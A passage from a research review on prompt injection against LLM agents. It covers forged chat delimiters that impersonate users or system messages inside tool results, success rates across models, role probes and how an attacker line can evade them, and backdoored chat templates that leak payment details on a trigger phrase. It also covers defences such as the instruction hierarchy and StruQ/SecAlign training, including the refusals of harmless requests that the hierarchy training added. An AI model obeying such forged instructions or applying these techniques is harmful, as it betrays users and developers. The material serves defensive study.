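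To reduce the effect of refusals, the researchers built a second test with 24 tasks, such as managing a calendar or a bank account. Any task could serve as the user's request or the attacker's. Each task required an action, so doing nothing never counted as success. The forged request succeeded at least 98.5% of the time against five of the six models, and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

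A model's resistance seems to depend on the setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model in this test but not in AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio in AgentDojo but followed every forged request in this test.

#### How much the attacker could do

These tests gave the attacker unusual freedom to insert any characters into a tool result, including line breaks and quotation marks, and the software passed them on unchanged. The attacker couldn't insert reserved tokens, because the forged markers always reached the model as ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues had found such forgeries less effective than those encoded as reserved tokens, but they still worked in these tests.

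Many real tools escape the text they return, which means that they replace line breaks and quotation marks with codes. Injected text then stays visibly inside a field of the tool's output and looks less like a new message. The researchers repeated the AgentDojo test for two models with restrictions of this kind, using the data formats YAML, which is AgentDojo's default, and JSON:

- GPT-5.4 followed forged requests at 86.6% of the control rate with YAML and 82.6% with JSON.
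- Claude Opus 5 did so at 83.6% of the control rate with JSON, but the attack did not succeed with YAML.

The format of a tool's output can therefore decide whether an attack on Opus 5 works, and it may help explain why Anthropic's own figures are so different. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested the model in its own software, which may restrict or check what reaches the model. Edelman and colleagues removed one such restriction to measure whether the model itself could tell a forged user from a real one. Both results can be correct, but developers who build agents on Opus 5 without Anthropic's safeguards can't rely on the lower figures.

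### Position, role and label

A genuine system message comes first in the input and has its own role, and its text often describes it as a policy. To separate these cues, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (*Position, Role or Label?*, 2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and changed only how they delivered them. In one scenario, instructions from different sources require different capitalisation styles for the same data field. The study covers 1,080 scenarios and nearly 1.9 million replies, and tests most models with reasoning off and on, for 26 configurations in total. Its percentages count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

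Message boundaries had a large effect even when the role stayed the same. When two conflicting lines shared one user message, the models went with the first line between 72% and 95% of the time. When each line had its own user message, they went with the first between 23% and 63% of the time. The models therefore use, or at least respond to, the markers between messages.

When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen configuration followed the policy less than half the time, and the Qwen 3 models followed it only 6% to 17% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank system and developer messages above user messages, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. The two families also use different chat formats, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

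Laddha and colleagues also sent the policy as an ordinary user message, with a line labelling it as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the labelled policy more often than the real system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This difference may come from the policy's position rather than from a label carrying more authority than the role itself. The chat templates for all these models put tool descriptions in the system or developer turn, so moving the policy out of that turn also changed its position relative to them. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the real system message never did worse than the labelled version.

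Other results show that the role can matter a great deal. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed a genuine developer message about 88% of the time and the labelled version only 54% to 63%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found almost no benefit from the system role on Gemma-3-27B, whose template merges the system message into the user's turn. With no delimiter between the two, the model has little to distinguish them by.

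A forged user message may also have more influence because it comes after the real one. When lines from the user, a tool and a saved note conflicted, Qwen 3 went with the later line 69% to 89% of the time. Position doesn't explain the high ratios in AgentDojo, because the genuine request in the control also came last.

The model's replies would seldom alert users to these conflicts. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. The tests used short English instructions with no attacker, and they measured which instruction a model follows rather than which sender it attributes the instruction to.

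### Comparing the model's reading with the true role

The software that runs a model always has access to the true role of each message, so it could detect role spoofing by checking whether the model has assigned any part of a tool result to another role.

The simplest way to detect an attack is to ask the model who sent what. Edelman and colleagues had the user quote passages from earlier messages and ask the model whether the user had sent them. In 1,000 conversations with attacks, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed part of the tool result every time, which revealed the attack. They made no such mistakes in conversations without attacks. But the extra questions require a lot of computation, and an attacker can add a line telling the model how to answer them. With that line, detection fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen.

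The researchers then trained role probes on whole conversations with many changes of speaker, rather than the single passages that Ye and colleagues had used. They filled the messages with random tokens, so the text had no style or meaning and the probe had to learn how genuine markers affect the activations. The probe gives every token a score for whether the model treats it as something other than tool output. The detector takes the highest score in each tool result, so an attacker can't lower it by adding harmless text. The detector caught every attack that included the misleading line.

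A detector's false-positive rate, the share of clean examples it flags, matters because an agent may read thousands of harmless tool results for each malicious one. If a service processes a million clean results a day, a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms. The researchers therefore compared detectors only at false-positive rates between 0% and 1%. On both models, their probes caught more than 99% of attacks with no false positives.

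The alternatives did worse:

- Probes trained directly on examples of attacks, including forged delimiters, caught fewer attacks.
- Probes trained only on content attacks caught fewer still.
- Probes based on Ye and colleagues' method also did significantly worse, even though the researchers chose the best of more than 100 versions for each model.

The attacks in the test ranged from imitated content alone to complete forgeries. A probe trained only on markers around random tokens still detected text that merely sounded like a user. This supports Ye and colleagues' idea that style and markers affect a shared internal feature, but it doesn't establish that this feature makes the model obey. In the LessWrong replication *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, swapping activations between successful and failed attacks changed the model's behaviour, but random changes of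 the same size changed it just as much. A detector can work whether or not the feature makes the model obey, as long as the probe's score rises when an attack succeeds.

The test leaves some doubt about how well the probe would work in practice. It included about 2,150 clean runs and conversations, so a true false-positive rate of one in a thousand could easily have produced no false alarms. The probe might also flag harmless tool results that contain other people's conversations, such as a customer's saved chat with a support agent. The researchers counted only attacks that fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, which is reasonable because the model had resisted the others without the probe. A harder test would use an attacker who knows the probe's weights and searches for text that fools the model without raising the probe's score.

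The detector can find only attacks that impersonate another role. A model can correctly recognise an instruction on a web page as part of a tool result and follow it anyway, and the probe's reading would then match the true role. Gupta and Tembey tested their version of the older role probes on a broad collection of injections, not all of which depended on impersonation. Overall, its AUROC was 0.707 on Qwen3.6 and 0.770 on Gemma 4, compared with 0.836 and 0.935 for the best detector on each model. Edelman and colleagues' probes might do better, but even perfect role probes would miss attacks that don't involve impersonation.

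## Experiments and audits on forged delimiters

In Edelman and colleagues' attacks, the forged markers always reached the model as ordinary tokens, but on many servers a marker typed into a message becomes the reserved token. Experiments on open-weight models have measured how much an attacker gains from this, and audits have examined how well common software prevents it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

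OpenAI compared typed markers to SQL injection when it published ChatML. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting the name a visitor types into a database command, between quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the name and the rest of the text as part of the command. This happens because the program joins the command and the data into one string before the database parses it.

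Chat software makes the same mistake when it inserts a web page into a template and then tokenizes the whole string. Markers typed in the page become reserved tokens, just like the template's own markers.

Database programmers prevent injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never parses the data as a command. A server can do something similar by tokenizing message contents separately, with reserved tokens switched off. This protects a language model less fully than a database, because a model also responds to the meaning of the text and may obey a forged message made entirely of ordinary tokens. The value of the fix therefore depends on how much of an attack's success comes from the reserved tokens rather than the wording.

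### How much a forged template adds

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured the combined effect of tokens and text by attacking six open-weight models in three of AgentDojo's settings: banking, travel and the messaging app Slack. In the control, a tool result contained the attacker's instruction in plain text, after a line demanding that the model follow it. The template version used the same wording, but forged delimiters in the model's own format presented the opening line as a system message and the instruction as a user message. The average attack success rate rose from 5.18% to 32.05%.

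| Model | Plain text | Forged template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% |

Every model resisted plain-text attacks best, but the amount by which forged delimiters raised the success rate varied widely. Success also depended on which model's template the attack used. Attacks using other models' templates succeeded at most 10.8% of the time against gpt-oss-120b and at most 3.3% against GLM-4.5. Qwen3 was more susceptible to other models' templates, and followed instructions in Kimi K2's format 47.0% of the time.

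Chang and colleagues also replaced the characters in the markers with near-identical ones, such as letters from a different alphabet, so that the tokenizer no longer recognised the markers. Success dropped to 17.5% for Qwen3, 0.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 1.5% for Llama 4, about the same as with plain text. The attack may therefore depend on reserved tokens, but the replacement changed the text as well as the tokens, so the test can't separate the two effects. They also ran the models through a hosted service, so they couldn't check which tokens the models received.

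The researchers tried to defend the model through the prompt by warning it about injected instructions, putting markers around tool results and repeating the user's request. On the two models they tested, the forged template still succeeded more often against these defences than plain-text injections did with no defences. Separate programs that detect injections lowered the success rate, but they removed the whole tool result whenever they flagged an injection, which often left the agent unable to finish the user's task.

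Other researchers have used forged or altered templates for jailbreaks, which get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

### The same text as different tokens

Zhan and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own server and chose the token IDs directly to separate tokens from text. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. An attack succeeds if the agent's next message calls the attacker's tool, which does something harmful in "direct harm" cases and collects the user's private data in "data stealing" cases.

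In each case, the tool result contained a forged system message with the attacker's instruction. The researchers prepared it in four versions:

| Version | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | reserved tokens | normal |
| Split | ordinary tokens | normal |
| Matched | reserved tokens | some ordinary words split into extra tokens |
| Plain text | none, only role names in ordinary words | normal |

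The first three versions decode to exactly the same text. The matched version is needed because splitting the markers also makes the input longer, by 7 to 33 tokens depending on the model. Those extra tokens might disrupt the attack on their own. The matched version adds the same number of tokens by cutting up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result, but leaves the markers whole. The researchers then define the gap as:

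gap = attack success rate (matched) − attack success rate (split)

On GLM-4.5, for example, direct-harm attacks succeeded 71.1% of the time in the matched version and 11.1% in the split version. If anything, the control probably makes this gap slightly too small, because the tokenizer would never cut ordinary words this way, and the odd pieces could weaken the matched attack.

| Model | Attack | Plain text | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap (points) |
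|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| | data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| | data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| | data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
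| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| | data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

The matched and reserved versions were always within 1.7 points of each other, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. Changing the markers from reserved to ordinary tokens lowered success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families. On Qwen3-8B, the change lowered success by only 8 points for direct harm and had no clear effect on data stealing.

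The large gaps persisted in several checks. The researchers repeated every test three to five times and counted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. A second program for running the models gave almost the same gap for Llama, 55.0 points against 55.2. Moving the extra tokens next to the markers reduced Llama's gap in one position, but it stayed above 40 points. Two other forged messages gave gaps of 55 and 62 points on Llama. On Qwen3-8B, one of these messages gave a gap of 19 points and the other gave none, because it succeeded about 94% of the time in every version. A single figure for Qwen3-8B can therefore be misleading.

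The gap also appeared in AgentDojo, where an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's whole task. It was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B, slightly more than in InjecAgent, and 6.8 points for the larger Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B's gap was 12.4 points on the banking tasks, much smaller than in InjecAgent. Attacks with reserved markers succeeded only 22.5% of the time there, so the rate had less room to fall, but splitting the markers still cut it to 6.7%.

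### What the text of a marker contributes

Comparing split markers, which are spelled in ordinary tokens, with plain text isolates the effect of the marker's spelling from that of the reserved token. Split markers raised the success rate of direct-harm attacks by 55 percentage points over plain text on Qwen3-8B but lowered it by 12 points on Llama. Llama apparently gives the reserved token a lot of weight, while the spelling alone only hinders the attack.

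Zhan and colleagues confirmed this by capitalising the first letter of each split marker, which didn't change its length or number of tokens. This lowered success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but raised or lowered it by less than 10 points on the other models, including Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B is therefore sensitive to the exact spelling of its markers, even when they are split into ordinary tokens.

It seems to do so partly by reasoning. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched this off, the success rate of split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while that of reserved markers rose slightly, so the gap between them grew from 8.1 points to 49.8. Without reasoning, the model also answered the split version without calling any tool in 64% of cases, up from 25%.

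Qwen3-32B's gap also grew, from 17.6 to 34.7 points. GLM-4.5's gap hardly changed, but only because split markers seldom worked on it even with reasoning. When reasoning was switched off, the versions without reserved tokens still lost at least 60% of their successes, compared with at most 16% for the versions with them.

In these tests, reasoning helped the attacker. A reserved token takes effect immediately, but a model that receives the same marker as ordinary tokens has to work out that the text describes a new message. Reasoning lets it do that, but evidently doesn't ensure that it then checks how a new system message got into a tool result.

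### One learned vector

A reserved token's number only tells the software which learned vector to look up. To test whether that vector carries the effect, Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers. The table gives the success rates on 510 direct-harm cases:

| Vector used at each forged marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the marker's own vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
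| the vector of a different reserved token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| the vector of the most similar ordinary token | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| the average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| *for comparison: markers split into ordinary tokens* | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama, a single vector at each marker is enough for the full effect, and it doesn't have to be the marker's own. An ordinary token's vector works equally well if it is similar enough to the marker's, but the average of the vectors for the tokens that spell out the marker does not work as well. On Qwen3-8B, the two replacements taken from ordinary tokens did no better than splitting the marker, although the differences on this model are only 6 or 7 points.

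The most surprising result is that other reserved tokens kept the attack at about full strength. The researchers used the end-of-text token for Qwen3-8B and a token that introduces a call to a built-in tool for Llama, neither of which normally opens a system message. The models seem to respond to a general sign that one piece of structure has ended and another has begun. Changing the forged message from system to user, with the same reserved tokens, altered the gap by less than 3 points on both models, which supports this interpretation. On GLM-4.5, however, the same change lowered the direct-harm gap by 25 points, because the split user marker was a much better attack on that model than the split system marker.

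### The effect of instruction tuning

If models learn this response from genuine chat markers, it should be weaker before chat training. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They couldn't count tool calls, because base models don't end their turns. Instead, they supplied the beginning of a tool call and compared the model's scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. The table shows how much reserved markers shift this comparison towards the attacker's tool, relative to split ones:

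| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a shift of +0.68 about doubles the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's, and a shift of −2.60 divides them by about 13. All three tuned versions clearly favoured the reserved markers, but none of the base models did. This fits the researchers' explanation that reserved markers appear during chat training only where a new message begins, so their vectors become a reliable sign of a new message.

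The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size. Seed-OSS-36B has the smallest value of the three tuned models, but its gap in attack success was close to 59 points. Supplying the start of the tool call also skips any reasoning the model would have done.

### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already split forged markers on Qwen3-8B and reached the opposite conclusion. They selected attacks that worked with a forged template but failed as a plain instruction. Cutting each marker into single characters lowered the probability of the tool call they were measuring from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the angle brackets with their HTML codes lowered it to 46.29%, and removing the brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on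 text that looks like a tag, not on special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each study measured. When they repeated the single-character split on their own Qwen3-8B cases, it lowered attack success by 54 points, far more than the tokenizer's usual split. When they applied Deng and colleagues' measure and selection rule to the same data, the probability fell from 99.998% to 99.860%, almost exactly the earlier result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same measure fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

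A probability that starts so close to 100% may barely change even when the attack has become much weaker. In Zhan and colleagues' version of the measure, the model also receives the start of a tool call and only has to name the tool, so it can score nearly 100% even if it would often have chosen not to call a tool.

The earlier study's other results are still valid. They show that the marker's text matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B, which is consistent with the effect of capitalising a letter. But it was a mistake to infer that reserved tokens don't matter, especially on other models.

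### Imitations that fool closed models

These findings may seem to conflict with Edelman and colleagues' tests, in which closed models often obeyed forged user messages even though every forged marker consisted of ordinary tokens. Chang and colleagues also had some success against closed models, whose real templates they didn't know. The gpt-oss template raised attack success on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's template raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted most of the templates, and the highest success rate against it was 10.3%.

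But forgeries in ordinary tokens can succeed despite a large gap, and they did so between 11% and 90% of the time in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment. The results for Qwen3-8B also show that text alone can be enough for a forgery to succeed, particularly if the model reasons before acting. Edelman and colleagues' forgeries had a further advantage because they continued the conversation in the user's voice, while Zhan and colleagues used one fixed block for each model family.

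It is unknown whether reserved tokens would make these attacks stronger, because outside researchers can't choose the tokens a closed model receives. Some of the tests also left little room for improvement. In their second test, Edelman and colleagues' forged requests already succeeded almost every time against five of six models. A comparison on those tasks would have the same problem as Deng and colleagues' measure.

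### What the tokenizer's option covers

Reserved tokens strengthen attacks on many open-weight models, so a server should keep them out of message contents. Hugging Face's option for splitting reserved tokens applies only to those that the model's configuration file declares "special". Many configurations don't declare the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning, so these reach the model unsplit even with the option on, and the software gives no warning.

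Zhan and colleagues checked how common this is among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. They encoded the spelling of every added token with the option on and off, and noted which ones stayed whole. They counted a token only if someone could enter it by typing it in a message. Many models share a tokenizer, so the 400 models had 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, at least one tool or reasoning marker stayed whole. Each of the 33 had between 1 and 19 such markers, with a median of 4.

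| Models | Tool and reasoning markers that stay whole |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 |
| Qwen3, Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, Seed-OSS-36B | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3, gpt-oss | 0 |

The census counts configurations rather than vulnerable services, and it describes what happens when a developer has turned the option on. The option is off by default, and when it is off, a server also lets through all the other reserved tokens.

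These markers are also less useful to an attacker than the ones that open a system message. Forgeries built only from them had success rates 18 to 51 points lower than those using a forged system message, but still 9 to 20 points higher with reserved tokens than with the same text in ordinary tokens. These markers also surround tool results, where text from strangers usually enters an agent's input.

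The researchers describe a more complete fix that resembles the one for databases. The server tokenizes its own template text and the untrusted text separately. For the untrusted text, it uses a copy of the tokenizer that can't recognise any reserved token, whether or not the configuration marks it as special. This did not change any of the 562 harmless tool results they checked, and agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. Text that quotes the markers, such as a guide to chat templates, would keep its wording but reach the model as different tokens. A few tokenizers need a modified version because their reserved tokens are part of the basic vocabulary.

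Separate tokenization stops attackers from using the genuine markers, but an attacker who adapted to it still came within 2 to 12 points of the success rate without any defence. The vector experiment helps explain why. On Llama, an ordinary token's vector could have the same effect as a reserved token's, so attackers may not need the genuine markers.

### HTML escaping in prompt templates

Some applications escape untrusted text before it reaches the tokenizer, often without their developers intending this as a defence. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied Handlebars, a template language that programmers also use for web pages. When a placeholder is in double braces, Handlebars converts angle brackets and other characters that have a meaning in HTML into codes in the inserted text. Triple braces insert the text unchanged, which Rashidi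 compares to pasting raw text into an SQL command.

This escaping incidentally disables delimiters written with angle brackets, such as those of ChatML and Llama 3. It doesn't change square brackets, colons or the hash signs that mark headings in Markdown. A forged turn is therefore the same with double or triple braces in an application that uses Human and Assistant labels.

Rashidi tested the effect in 5,760 trials on four models. In half of the attacks, the injected text told the model to abandon its task and print a certain word. These are the success rates for GPT-4o mini:

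| Forged format | Markers that survive escaping | Unescaped | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and Assistant labels | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| no delimiters | – | 88% | 90% |

Escaping helped only against formats whose markers it changes. Deng and colleagues likewise found that HTML codes weakened their attack on Qwen3-8B. But in the last row, GPT-4o mini usually obeyed the instruction without any delimiters, and forged ChatML or Llama markers made it less likely to obey. The choice of model mattered more than escaping. Averaged over all formats, escaping reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every attack with or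 without escaping.

All these models are now fairly old. The test program also put the developer's instructions and the untrusted text in a single user message, as is common, so the instructions did not have the protection of a system role. The forged markers probably reached the models as ordinary text, and Rashidi expects escaping to make a larger difference on servers that turn typed markers into reserved tokens. To rely on escaping, developers would need to match it to the characters in their model's delimiters, and it would still not change an instruction written in plain words.

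### Tampered templates

An attacker who can change the chat template does not need to forge delimiters. Many people run open-weight models from GGUF files, which bundle the weights, tokenizer settings and template. Volunteers often make these files instead of the model's developers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates.

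The researchers altered templates to check the user's latest message for an ordinary phrase, such as a request to answer precisely. If the phrase was there, the template added a hidden system instruction before the developer's own. Otherwise, it produced the same input as the original template. The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can be hundreds of lines long, and did not change the model's weights.

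The researchers tested this on 18 models from seven families. When a trigger phrase activated the hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions dropped from about 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, accuracy stayed close to normal. In another test, a browsing agent with a tampered template bought items from a mock shop. In all four trials that triggered the instruction, it sent the payment details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. The tampered files also passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

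Fogel and colleagues made these files themselves, so their study shows that the attack is possible but isn't evidence that anyone has used it on the public. An attacker would still have to persuade people to download the altered model, but defences against forged delimiters wouldn't help those who did. The template puts the hidden instruction between genuine markers, so splitting typed markers has no effect on it. A role probe wouldn't detect the attack either, because the model would be correctly identifying a real system message.

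In 2024, researchers reported that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a malicious template run any code on the user's computer. Restricting what templates can do fixes that flaw, but it doesn't stop a template from adding text, which many legitimate templates do.

The most direct check is to compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's developer published. Volunteers also correct errors in official templates, so a difference doesn't prove tampering, and someone has to read the changed lines. Logging the complete input after the template has run would also help, but the log would show a hidden instruction only if the test conversation happened to contain the phrase that triggers it.

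## Trials of training and architecture that mark roles more firmly

Tokenizer settings can stop an attacker from using genuine markers, but a model may still obey a forged message made of ordinary tokens, so other defences change the model. Some train it to rank messages by role, while others attach the role to every token in a form that nobody can type. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use probes to look for signs of attacks in its activations.

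### Training a model to rank roles

OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy began with Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared the chat models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, because an order on a web page could override the developer's. Their training data treated lower-ranked instructions in two ways:

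- If an instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, the model learned to follow it. The researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and put the pieces in messages of different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once.
- If an instruction conflicted with the higher-ranked ones or had nothing to do with them, the model learned to answer as though it had never seen it, or to refuse if it couldn't continue.

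In one example, the model's task in the system message is to list the main verbs in a text. An attacker has written in the text that the model is now a greeting bot and must output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", the two verbs in the attacker's sentences. The researchers assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in web pages and other tool results.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version trained without it. Robustness rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on attacks they had left out of training, such as jailbreaks. Explaining the hierarchy in a system message was much less effective. General ability stayed about the same, but the model trained on this data refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to provoke such refusals.

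OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini. Willison (2024) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the model and found that the hierarchy had little effect on common prompt injections.

#### OpenAI's newer training set

Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge, which OpenAI released in March 2026, treats the hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable answers. Let B₀ be all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions from role i, counting down from system to tool. Then:

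Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message requires JSON and the user asks for French. An answer in JSON with French text satisfies both. If a tool result then contains a request for plain text without JSON, no answer can satisfy all three, so the model should ignore the request in the tool result.

Each training task has a high-ranked instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a blank space for a lower-ranked message. A short program can check whether the model followed the instruction. A second model fills the space with an attack, tries it on the model in training and revises it using the program's result. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model in training for following the high-ranked instruction. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure shows that the model ranks instructions poorly, not that it lacks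 ability.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents rose from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model, 11.7% with the trained one, and 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own answers for violations.

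A model can do well on such tests by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included tasks in the training with harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the developer has said isn't confidential. A version trained without these tasks was slightly more robust, at 95.7%, but its score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

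The full training also lowered the model's win rate against OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference from 0.46 to 0.40. Science and mathematics scores held up.

#### More levels, and mislabelled text

Other researchers have extended the hierarchy or changed how they produce training data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and builds the severity of a violation into the loss. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the answers, so neither a human nor a model has to write them.

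Models still have trouble with long hierarchies. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that every model's accuracy on coding tasks fell as the number of levels rose from 6 to 12. The number of conflicting instructions also rose, from none to as many as 11, so the added levels may not be the only cause.

A model can apply the hierarchy correctly and still obey an attacker if it is wrong about a message's role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training on the hierarchy gives text with a privileged label more influence, so a harness that mislabels untrusted text becomes more dangerous. A forged user message also becomes more dangerous if the model takes it for a real one.

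### Training on reserved delimiters

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), short for "structured queries", is a stricter design with only two ranks. It divides the input into a prompt, whose instructions the model should follow, and data, whose instructions it should always ignore. Reserved tokens separate the two. Before the data reaches the model, a filter removes text that could disrupt this format. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on a mixture of normal examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, which the correct answer did not follow.

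They paid special attention to attacks that imitate a finished exchange. Suppose an application asks a model whether an email is trying to sell something. The attacker ends the email with a forged response label and the answer "yes", then adds a forged instruction label and a new order. The filter removes any genuine delimiters from the email, so the attacker has to use ones that look similar.

StruQ lowered the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to below 2%. Attacks that search automatically for effective wording were harder to stop. The success rate of one fell from 97% to 9% on Llama, but the rate for GCG, which uses the model's gradients to guide the search, fell only from 97% to 58%.

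Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute this weakness to StruQ's training loss:

L = −ln p(y_w | x)

Here x is an input that contains an injection, and y_w is the answer to the genuine instruction. The loss falls as y_w becomes more probable, but it doesn't include y_l, the answer to the injected instruction. In a simplified case, training could raise the probability of y_w from 0.3 to 0.6 by making other answers less probable, while y_l stays at 0.2. SecAlign uses both answers and trains the model to prefer y_w to y_l.

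SecAlign's training used only plain injections and imitated exchanges, but its tests included stronger attacks. The handwritten attacks never succeeded. Success rates for the automated searches were mostly below 10%, less than a quarter of StruQ's, even though the attacker had full access to the model. The models remained about as useful as before.

Its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), varies the injection's position in the training data and trains on the original model's own answers, so that training changes little besides security. It needs no extra computation after training.

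Ignoring every instruction in the data works for a task such as summarising an email, but less well for an agent, because users sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document, such as a setup guide.

### Whether this training teaches roles

A model can resist attacks without distinguishing between roles if it has learned what attacks usually look like. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *The Illusion of Role Separation* by moving the same sentence from one role to another.

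In one of their examples, the system message tells a financial assistant to refuse to give specific investment advice, and a user asks whether to invest in Tesla or cryptocurrency. The researchers added a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints, either in the user message, where it has no authority over the developer's rules, or in the system message, where it comes from the developer.

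The original GPT-3.5 model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. Training on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' hierarchy nearly removed this difference, with refusal rates of 99.8% and 99.2% respectively.

Refusing is defensible in the second case, because the developer's message contradicts itself. But if training had made the model rely more on roles, the difference between the two placements should have grown, and it shrank from 26 points to less than one. The researchers built the training data themselves, so the result may not hold for OpenAI's own models. But IH-Challenge has a related ambiguity, because it places adversarial instructions only in lower-ranked messages, and a model could learn to reject that kind of text in any role.

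#### Two shortcuts

Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples to study roles separately from attack patterns. In each example, the system message set a task, and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a new request. The model learned to treat the user message as material, and it resisted many attacks that were not in its training data. On one set of attacks, resistance rose from 10% to 90%.

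But the model had partly learned to recognise tasks instead of roles. It still obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, a task similar to those in the training data's system messages. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of system prompt extraction attempts that the model resisted on the TensorTrust test from 33% to 96%.

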